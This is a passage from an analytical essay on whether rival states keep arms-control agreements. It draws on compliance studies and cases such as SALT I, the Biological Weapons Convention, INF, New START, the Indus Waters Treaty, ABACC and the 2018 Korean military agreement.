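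The 90% figure is more useful for predicting whether Washington and Beijing would keep an agreement that both had freely chosen. For predicting whether they would ever accept a strict limit on frontier AI, it matters more that the rivals signed only ten deals out of 100. It would also be a mistake to apply the 90% to an eleventh deal signed only under outside pressure, since the rivals had already signed the easy ones. Werner and Yuen's finding about ceasefires is a real example of this problem.

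The real data have a further bias in the same direction. Studies of alliances probably understate how reliable allies are, because enemies attack the weak alliances. A compliance rate for treaties between rivals would probably overstate how reliable rivals are. Comparing the two rates would therefore make rivals look more reliable, relative to allies, than they are.

In a wider review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined 224 studies of what treaties achieve. Treaties on trade and finance generally worked, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help. This supports Downs and colleagues' argument about enforcement, and it suggests that rivalry is only part of the problem, because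 most of these treaties include many friendly states, which also failed to change what they did.

Trade treaties may do better because a country usually notices a new tariff quickly and can answer with one of its own. An AI agreement between two rivals could work the same way only if each could see what the other was doing and respond proportionately. But Hoffman and colleagues' result is an average over very different treaties, so particular security agreements could still work, and the ceasefire and NPT studies suggest that some do.

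The economists Eslava and Esteves (2026) tried a different way to address selection. They studied treaties and conflict from 1850 to 2014 using worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affected some pairs of states more than others. A worldwide surge is less likely than a single treaty to reflect how two particular governments felt about each other. They found that these surges made peace more likely between states of unequal strength and protected small countries from wars with greater powers. This is encouraging for treaties in general, but it may not apply to the United States and China, which are much closer in strength.

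None of these studies matches treaties between rivals with similar treaties between allies. Nonaggression promises come closest to allowing this comparison, since allies make them too. Andrew Long, Timothy Nordstrom and Kyeonghi Baek found in 2007 that allies stayed at peace with each other for longer if their alliance included a promise of nonaggression or of settling disputes peacefully. But allies that set up organisations to arbitrate their disagreements came into serious conflict sooner, perhaps because the allies with the worst disagreements were the ones that needed them.

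This result and that of Mattes and Vonnahme suggest that a written promise may help both allies and other states that could fight. But the two studies used different samples and methods, so comparing them cannot show whether a promise helps rivals less than allies.

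## American arms treaties with Moscow

The United States has been making arms agreements with Moscow for more than fifty years, both when relations were fairly good and when the two countries feared war, so we can also compare periods within a single rivalry. If hostility breaks agreements, most breaches and withdrawals should have come in the hostile years.

The table covers the main agreements. NTM stands for national technical means, which are each side's own satellites and sensors. Détente was the easing of tensions between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. The descriptions of relations are rough judgements, and scholars disagree about some of them.

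| Agreement | Relations at signing | Monitoring | Known violations | How it ended | Relations at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | Détente | Each navy's own observation, regular meetings | Occasional dangerous manoeuvres | Neither side has withdrawn | – |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Détente | NTM | Late dismantling of some Soviet launchers | Expired in 1977, but both sides kept observing it | Détente, weakening |
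| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Détente | NTM | Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | US withdrew in 2002 | Fairly good |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Détente | None | Large secret Soviet programme | Still in force | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | Improving | Inspections, NTM | Banned Russian cruise missile | US withdrew in 2019 | Bad |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty (1990) | Good | Inspections, data exchange | Disputes over Soviet and Russian equipment | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023 | Worsening, then very bad |
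| START I (1991) | Good | Inspections, missile test data, NTM | Minor disputes | Expired on schedule in 2009 | Fairly good |
| Open Skies (1992) | Good | Observation flights | Russian limits on some flights | US withdrew in 2020, Russia in 2021 | Bad |
| New START (2010) | Fairly good | Inspections, data exchange, NTM | Russian refusal of inspections | Russia suspended it in 2023, expired in 2026 | Very bad |

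The two countries signed all nine treaties in years when relations were good or improving. Withdrawals and suspensions came mostly in bad years, though the United States left the ABM Treaty in a fairly good one. Secret violations are harder to fit into this pattern, because the largest began during détente.

### SALT I and what satellites could count

In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warning that an arms race would bring "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples" (quoted in Perkovich, *No Losers*). The letter began the process that led to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which in May 1972 produced the ABM Treaty and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, usually called SALT I.

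SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, meaning underground silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Silos take months to build and cannot move, so satellites can count them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States could accept the smaller number because it had more bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit.

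Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried. Both sides spent the 1970s fitting several warheads to each missile, and each added thousands without violating SALT I. The agreement required almost no change from the United States, which had no plans to build more silos. It constrained the Soviet Union more, since the Soviets had been adding over 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, although that programme had probably begun to slow before the signing.

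The two governments discussed suspected violations privately in a joint commission. In 1973, for example, American analysts noticed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. Soviet officials said these were launch-control centres, and later evidence supported this explanation. The Soviet Union complained about shelters that covered American silos during construction, and the United States eventually changed its practice. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling some old launchers, and it caught up within months.

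SALT I covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements were limited in this way because inspections would have revealed too much.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military value, so it was willing to sign a ban it could not verify.

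Within about two years of signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government was expanding its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian developer of drugs and vaccines, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a weapons accident but could not inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

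This is the most serious breach in the record. It is hard to blame on hostility, because the Soviet Union began it when relations were about as good as they got during the Cold War. A simpler explanation is that, without monitoring, there was little to deter cheating. Distrust may still have contributed, because some Soviet officials believed the United States had secretly kept its own programme.

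Inspections might not have prevented the breach. The equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and many of the sites that have it belong to companies with trade secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial information and American work on defence against biological weapons. The transparency–security trade-off therefore remained a problem ten years after the Cold War.

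### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty began as an offer that Moscow was meant to reject. In November 1981 Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded President Reagan to propose that both sides give up all their intermediate-range missiles. Perkovich cites the proposal as evidence that hawkish governments sometimes have to appear interested in arms control to get money for new weapons. Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe, and talks resumed in 1985. In 1987, to general surprise, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles.

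The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the plants. They could visit other declared sites at short notice.

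The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, after thirteen years. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and later displayed the missile, giving its range as 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. It also accused the United States of building launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019.

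Russia kept the treaty while inspectors were present and broke it after they left, but the inspections were not the only reason it complied. In the 1990s Russia was also poorer, on better terms with the United States and less able to develop new missiles. The inspectors mostly watched sites connected with the old missiles, and could have missed a new one made elsewhere. American intelligence discovered the 9M729 without any inspections, though it could not make Russia give the missile up.

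Russia may also have come to see the INF Treaty as a bad deal. Perkovich argues that a party becomes more interested in cheating or leaving when the military balance shifts against it, and suggests that this may have been true of Russia. Putin complained in 2007 that other countries near Russia were free to build intermediate-range missiles while Russia was not. The Trump administration later made a similar complaint about China, which had a large force of these missiles and had never been a party to the treaty.

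### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 each superpower let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions because of a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974 but not ratified. The treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Reagan administration thought the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit several times.

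The evidence came from seismometers far from the test site. These instruments measure the magnitude of the shock, from which analysts estimate the yield, or explosive force. The usual relationship has the form

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

where a depends on the rock under the site and b is roughly 0.75. The rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so a is larger for Semipalatinsk. Suppose the difference is 0.35. An analyst who used the Nevada value would overestimate each Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, and would take a legal test of 120 kilotons for one of about 350. American officials already corrected for part of the difference, but many seismologists thought they were not correcting enough.

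The administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses show how much of it is left from moment to moment. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which depends on the yield. Soviet officials preferred to rely on seismometers.

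The two governments tried both approaches in the experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had agreed to keep the yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. They also recorded the explosions on their own seismometers and exchanged data on some earlier tests.

The on-site measurements gave seismologists an explosion of known size to calibrate their estimates. The results supported those who thought American estimates of Soviet yields had been too high. On the corrected scale, there was no good evidence of a pattern of Soviet violations, though one explosion could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a verification protocol that allowed on-site measurements for the larger tests, and the treaty finally entered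 into force that December.

The experiment put secrets at risk. A cable so close to a bomb can pick up electrical signals from the explosion that can reveal how the weapon works. The two sides used equipment that blocked these signals but let through the later ones needed to estimate the yield. Foreign scientists also spent weeks at sites that had been closed to them, though each host chose which device to explode, so it could keep its most sensitive designs out of the experiment.

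*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) cites these joint experiments as evidence that governments can change their minds about how much information they need to verify an agreement. (The paper connects the experiments with the Partial Test Ban Treaty, but the dispute over yields concerned the later threshold treaty.) The example is a good one because the two governments had argued about Soviet compliance for years, and a technical trial answered much of the question. But both governments had to agree to the trial, and they did so in 1987, when relations were already improving and both still wanted the limit in question.

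### New START and what has replaced it

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reports that each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could pick a missile and count the warheads on it, while covers hid their design. This solved the problem of verifying warhead counts, which SALT I had avoided.

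Inspections under New START continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, although relations were bad and the United States was accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty. They stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The two governments still extended New START for five years in February 2021. In August 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return.

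Russia suspended New START in February 2023. According to Kommersant's *Гатилов* (2026), a report on the views of Russia's envoy in Geneva, Moscow blamed American violations and changed circumstances, including Ukrainian attacks on its bomber bases, which it said NATO specialists had assisted. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep giving notice of missile launches, but would not admit inspectors. The State Department judged in early 2025 that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the previous year and may at times have slightly exceeded it. So Russia stopped cooperating with verification years before any strong sign that it had abandoned the limits.

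In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for at least another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without any binding limit on their strategic weapons. Trump wrote that New START was a bad deal and wanted experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*.

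Nothing comparable had replaced New START by the end of 2026. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If there was such a deal, it did not produce a treaty. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under the current conditions. Moscow had said it intended to keep observing the treaty's limits, but no inspectors could check whether it did.

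On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but sets no limits or timetable. Putin said it would not force any country to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result useful but "woefully insufficient". The three countries had held formal nuclear discussions with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions.

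China's position may be changing a little. Beijing has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition before the summit. But Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to the Chinese build-up, which he said would be hard for him.

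It is too early to say whether Russia and the United States will now build up their forces. Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch* reports estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads in January 2026, up from 1,588 in 2022, while the American number stayed at about 1,770. These figures do not show that either side broke New START's limit of 1,550, even though both are higher, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while SIPRI also counts the weapons stored at bomber bases. The estimates also date from just before the treaty expired, so they don't cover what has happened since.

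### Did failures follow hostility?

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is the clearest case of an agreement that ended without much hostility. The United States gave notice in December 2001, while Russia was helping it in Afghanistan. In May 2002, a month before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which called for further nuclear cuts with little verification. Perkovich notes that Russia was complying with the ABM Treaty. American officials wanted to build defences against missiles from Iran, North Korea and other states, and the treaty prevented this.

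Good relations may have made it easier for the United States to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, because Russia was weak and wanted to be on good terms with Washington. Russia responded by giving up START II, which had never entered into force, but it continued to observe START I. The United States therefore faced few short-term consequences for leaving. Perkovich thinks the longer-term effect was that many countries now doubt that the United States will keep its agreements.

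By contrast, the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk did not prevent other agreements, even though it came in a hostile period. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only near a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help to guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Egel and Vaynman point out that the two governments went on to conclude the INF Treaty and START I, although many Americans had wanted to address Soviet cheating before making any new agreement.

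In response to the violation, the United States announced in 1988 that it would not conclude START while the radar was still standing. The Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it, and the two sides signed START I in 1991. This case is better evidence that rivals can detect and correct a violation than that they can ignore one. But the Soviet promise came six years after the radar was discovered. That delay was acceptable for an unfinished radar but would be far too long for a weapon that could decide a war.

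Soviet violations seem to have helped end SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979. Egel and Vaynman say the violations did not bring the treaty down, but the evidence for that is weaker than they suggest. The Soviet Union tested a new missile, the SS-25, and encrypted test data that it was supposed to leave readable. The US Senate never approved the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan cited Soviet violations when he stopped observing its limits in 1986. The cheating did not, however, prevent later treaties.

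According to Perkovich, Russia has usually cheated on arms agreements, while the United States has usually withdrawn from them. He suggests that governments without opposition parties or a free press may find it less risky to cheat, and that Americans appear to think their country is powerful enough to leave agreements without serious consequences. If so, the way an agreement fails depends partly on the government concerned, and will not change much when relations get better or worse.

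Third countries also contributed to the end of several treaties. Iran and North Korea were important to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and China to the end of the INF Treaty. When New START expired, Washington wanted a new agreement that included China. A treaty between two rivals can therefore lose its value to one of them because of what a third country does. The same could happen to a treaty between allies, so these cases are not strong evidence that rivalry itself ended the treaties.

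### Two readings of the record

Egel and Vaynman conclude that arms control is possible whether relations are good or bad. They regard the INF Treaty as a product of tense relations and SALT I as a product of détente. Negotiations often last for years, so waiting for relations to improve before starting can mean missing the chance to sign.

They also think a treaty can be worth keeping after the other side has violated it. The United States had complained since at least 2010 that Russia was not fully complying with the Open Skies treaty, under which each member let the others fly unarmed observation planes over its territory. The flights still gave Washington important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. The United States could show the photographs to allies, or use them in a dispute with Russia, without revealing what its spy satellites could do. It lost this source of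 photographs when it withdrew from the treaty.

A sceptic could point out that every treaty in the table except the INF Treaty came from détente, the end of the Cold War or the brief improvement in relations around 2010. The INF Treaty is the best example of an agreement from a tense period, but the talks collapsed in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and succeeded after Gorbachev had been in power for more than two years. This pattern fits Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is least needed. Perkovich replies to such critics that arms control and political relations affect each other, and that seeking restraint can improve relations. That could also explain the pattern, but the dates alone cannot show whether the search for restraint or the improvement in relations came first.

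Sceptics can also question how much the treaties changed. SALT I did not limit warheads, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet programme. Perkovich reports that the United States once had about 31,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 40,000, and that Washington and Moscow now have roughly 4,000 strategic warheads each, but treaties do not account for all of the fall. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without signing anything or agreeing on inspections. The end of the Cold War would probably have brought large cuts even without START I.

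A government can also design a limit to hold back the other side's strongest weapons, so *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns against treating negotiations as a sign that two governments have become more cooperative. On this view, the treaties lasted while they were useful in the competition and ended when they no longer were. The theory of repeated bargaining, which assumes that rivals make agreements out of self-interest, predicts the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that such agreements are useless.

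The sceptic seems to be right about when rivals sign agreements, but there is less reason to doubt that they keep them, because hostility alone has not been enough to end several of these agreements. The ABM Treaty survived the hostility of the early 1980s, and New START's inspections survived the annexation of Crimea. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which tells warships and aircraft to keep their distance and not simulate attacks on each other, was useful mainly because the two navies were hostile.

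### Limits of evidence from one rivalry

Nine agreements are too few for reliable statistics, especially because they are not independent. The two sides signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty on the same day, and New START borrowed much of its approach from START I. A single event can also end several forms of cooperation at once. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States broke off talks on strategic stability and Russia stopped admitting inspectors. Counting these as two separate tests of how hostility affects cooperation would be misleading.

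Relations are also easy to describe in a way that fits the result. Someone who knows that the INF Treaty succeeded may call 1987 a thaw, while someone who wants to show that enemies can cooperate may call it tense. A fairer test would rate relations year by year without using the treaties as evidence. Even then, historians would know less about Soviet motives than American ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that few Soviet records are available.

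Some of the agreements may not have been between rivals. Thompson and Dreyer date the end of the rivalry to 1989, which would mean that Washington and Moscow made only the four agreements of 1972 and the INF Treaty as rivals. The inspections under START I and the CFE Treaty would then show what former rivals could accept just after their rivalry ended. New START is still evidence that limits and inspections can continue for years when relations turn hostile again.

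The biggest problem with generalizing from these treaties is that the American-Russian rivalry is unusual. Perkovich points out that of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals or reductions in them. Their forces were large and roughly equal from the 1970s onwards, each could destroy the other, and for most of that time neither had to worry much about a third nuclear power. The American-Russian record shows that agreements between rivals can last, and sometimes why they end, but it probably overstates how often rivals reach them.

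## Regional rivals, and allies who broke agreements

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947 and still dispute Kashmir, but they have also signed agreements on rivers, nuclear sites, missile tests and prisoners. In 2025 India suspended the most important of these, the Indus Waters Treaty, yet the two governments still exchange lists of their nuclear sites every January. The rivalry is the same in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why one agreement broke down and the other did not.

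### Rivers and nuclear sites in South Asia

The World Bank brokered the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan in 1960. India may use the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin freely. The three western rivers belong mainly to Pakistan, although India may build hydroelectric plants on them if they store little water. Pakistan gets about 80% of the basin's flow, according to Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?*. Both governments kept the treaty in force through the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999.

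On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the next day placed the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". India said it would not restore the treaty until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism" (quoted in Khan 2026, *The river in between*).

India stopped attending the treaty's joint commission and sharing data on the rivers. The water kept flowing much as before. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can't use much more of the western rivers until it builds new reservoirs. The larger effect may come later. The Indian Express' *River sharing can’t ignore bilateral ties* reports that India is moving ahead with projects that the treaty would have delayed until any Pakistani objections had been dealt with. Pakistani officials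 also claim to have seen unusual changes in river levels, according to Arab News' *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’* (2026).

On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled unanimously that the Indus Waters Treaty was still in force. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the judges found that the treaty has no clause letting one side suspend it, and that even if Pakistan did sponsor terrorism, this would not be a material breach of a treaty about water. They also told India not to pour concrete above certain levels at its Ratle dam until 90 days after a neutral engineer rules on the design, probably in July 2027. India, which had refused to take part, rejected the ruling and says the court has no jurisdiction.

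If the court is right, this is an open breach. India announced it, so better monitoring would have made no difference. The two governments still had not repaired it nineteen months later. On 22 November 2026 a Pakistani minister visiting New Delhi offered to discuss the treaty if India formally invited him to, according to Nhân Dân's *Pakistan đề nghị Ấn Độ thảo luận về Hiệp ước*, but India had said three days earlier that its position was unchanged.

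India and Pakistan's agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites grew out of a fear of air raids. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence that India might bomb Pakistani uranium enrichment plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders promised in 1985 not to attack each other's sites, and their governments signed the agreement in 1988.

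India and Pakistan have exchanged the latitude and longitude of their nuclear sites every 1 January since 1992. After the Pahalgam attack, Pakistan said it would exercise a right to hold all its agreements with India in abeyance, according to ThePrint. The two countries fought for four days in May 2025, but they still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026, for the 35th time in a row, according to Hindustan Times' *Hostile India, Pakistan swap lists of nuclear installations, prisoners*.

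The exchange reveals very little. There are no inspectors, and each side decides which sites to list. In the 1999 lists, the only ones that are public, the two sides left the seconds off their coordinates. Mehmood calculates that, with further rounding, a site could be anywhere within three to six kilometres of the stated point, an area of up to 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the lists give only a nearby town. These locations are too vague for aiming a missile but good enough to mark an area that pilots should avoid. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help implement the agreement, but India refused because it feared Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections.

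Critics such as Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy analyst, think the agreement is mostly symbolic and that fear of retaliation is what protects the sites. If so, it is one of the agreements that states keep without changing what they do. Mehmood replies that both militaries were able to spend less on air defences around their nuclear sites and keep them at normal alert. That would be a real benefit, but the evidence is thin because military plans are secret. Still, neither side is confirmed to have attacked a nuclear site since 1988. During the fighting in May 2025, people on social media claimed that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) knew of no radiation leak.

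India and Pakistan can each retaliate in kind for an attack on a reactor, but Pakistan is downstream and has no water to withhold from India, so it has to threaten something much bigger. The chairman of its senate said in November 2026 that any attempt to divert its water would be "an act of war", a threat that is hard to believe for a small diversion. Providing a list of coordinates is also almost no burden, while the water treaty restricts how India can use rivers that cross its territory. India argues that population growth, energy needs and climate change have made the treaty outdated, and it asked to renegotiate in 2023, two years before the attack. In Fearon's model, a state with a bad deal has less to lose by breaking it.

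India put up with these disadvantages for 65 years, though, so they don't explain why it acted when it did. The attack gave India a reason to act, and by then India was much stronger than Pakistan. The agreements differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most.

The Indus case also counts against the common recommendation that agreements include ways to resolve violations. Egel and Vaynman argue that such procedures, like the consultative commissions in American–Soviet treaties, could help agreements last longer. The Indus treaty had a commission, neutral experts and a court, and India abandoned all of them. India particularly resented having the same dispute before an expert and a court at once. The nuclear agreement has no such procedures, and Mehmood suggests adding a commission to it.

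### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are the usual example of rivals who accepted each other's nuclear inspectors. Both had military governments in the 1970s and enrichment or reprocessing projects that they had not opened to full inspection, and they had long competed for influence in South America. In 1991 they set up ABACC, a joint agency that sends inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear plants. The IAEA inspects alongside it.

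Relations between Argentina and Brazil had begun to improve more than ten years before they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency. In 1979 the two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil's president about its secret enrichment plant just before it told the public. Both countries had civilian presidents by 1985, the year Thompson and Dreyer give for the end of the rivalry. Brazil's president visited the Argentine plant in 1987, and Argentina's president visited a Brazilian one the next year. Inspectors came only after all this, so ABACC is not good evidence that states will accept inspectors from a country they expect to fight.

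The inspections may still have been necessary. Brazil's armed forces still had a secret nuclear programme in the late 1980s, including a deep shaft in the Amazon that looked suitable for a test explosion. President Fernando Collor closed the shaft in 1990. Neither civilian government could be sure that it knew everything its own military was doing, let alone the other country's. The visits and then the inspections probably made it harder to return to secrecy. The inspections have also continued when the two presidents were barely on speaking terms, as in the early 2020s.

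The trade-off between transparency and security outlasted the rivalry. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying it wanted to protect their design. Inspectors eventually accepted an arrangement that let them check the uranium and pipework without a full view of the machines. By then Argentina had little to fear from this, and the dispute was mainly between Brazil and the IAEA.

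### The Korean military agreement

North and South Korea signed their agreement in September 2018, during a brief period of summits. They promised to stop artillery drills and large field exercises near the border, keep aircraft out of a strip on either side of it, and create buffer zones at sea. Each side demolished ten guard posts and disarmed another. In December 2018, for the first time, soldiers from each side crossed the border to check that the other had done so.

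The agreement weakened after talks between North Korea and the United States failed in 2019. North Korea fired coastal artillery inside a buffer zone that November, and in 2022 it fired hundreds of shells into the zones and sent drones across the border. South Korea sent drones north in response. Its defence ministry counted 17 North Korean violations by the end of 2022, but the government kept the agreement.

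The military agreement collapsed over a spy satellite that North Korea launched on 21 November 2023, in violation of UN resolutions but not of the agreement. The next day, South Korea suspended the limits on flights so that it could watch the border from the air. North Korea then announced that it would restore all the military measures it had given up, and began rebuilding guard posts. In June 2024, after North Korea had sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish, South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement.

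After a series of open breaches, both sides suspended the agreement. The breaches were easy to detect because shells and guard posts near a heavily watched border are hard to hide. In August 2025 South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, promised to restore the agreement in stages, but he could not restore North Korea's compliance.

As in the Indus case, South Korea suspended part of the agreement to punish the North for conduct outside it. That part had also restricted the South more than the North, because the South had better surveillance aircraft. Agreements between rivals may be especially likely to be suspended in this way, because rivals have many disputes and few other forms of cooperation to withdraw. However, it is easiest for a government to withdraw cooperation it no longer values much, so the governments that suspended these agreements may have been looking for a reason to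 do so.

### Britain, the United States and the McMahon Act

Studies of arms control rarely cover how similar agreements between allies turned out. In one of the closest equivalents, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to build an atomic bomb together. In September 1944 they also agreed to continue full collaboration after the war unless both sides agreed to end it.

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The Act made it a crime to give nuclear weapons information to any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised, and someone had misfiled the American copy of the 1944 document among papers on naval equipment. Senator McMahon later said Congress would not have passed the Act in that form if he had known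 of the wartime agreement.

Ignorance explains only part of this. Truman did know of the promises, and four months before he signed, he had refused a British request for help with building nuclear plants. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and little need for British help. The arrest of a British scientist for passing secrets to Moscow had also made sharing unpopular.

The Act was public, so Britain could see that a close ally had broken the agreement, but it had no good way to punish the breach. Britain decided to build a bomb alone and tested it in 1952. The two countries restored limited exchanges in 1948, but full cooperation took another ten years. It suffered another setback in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working for Britain, confessed to passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

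In July 1958 Congress amended the Act and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so it had something to offer, and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, so Washington wanted help. A common enemy and language had not been enough to restore cooperation since 1946. The two governments restored it in 1958 mainly because the United States now had more to gain.

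### Secret weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea started a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of the troops defending it. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest would stay. The government negotiated with France to buy a plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials began to scrutinise such purchases after India's nuclear test in 1974, and by the end of that year the embassy in Seoul had concluded that South Korea was in the early stages of building a bomb.

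South Korea joined the NPT in April 1975 but kept trying to buy the plant from France. The United States warned South Korea that the purchase would endanger their whole security partnership. It also pressured France and held up credit for a reactor. South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976. The programme was a secret attempt to get around a promise, although much of it came before South Korea was legally bound. Historians disagree about how much work continued until Park's death in 1979.

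South Korea's compliance was still incomplete. In 2004 it admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000 without reporting either. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, although it later referred Iran. South Korea had volunteered the information and the amounts were very small, so the lenient treatment may have had little to do with its being an American ally.

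Taiwan's violations were more serious. It began its programme after China tested a bomb in 1964, and continued it after joining the NPT. In 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was preparing to extract plutonium, partly because of IAEA inspectors' findings. That September its premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised to stop all such work. The next year the United States found that Taiwan had not fully stopped, and made it dismantle facilities and temporarily shut down its research reactor.

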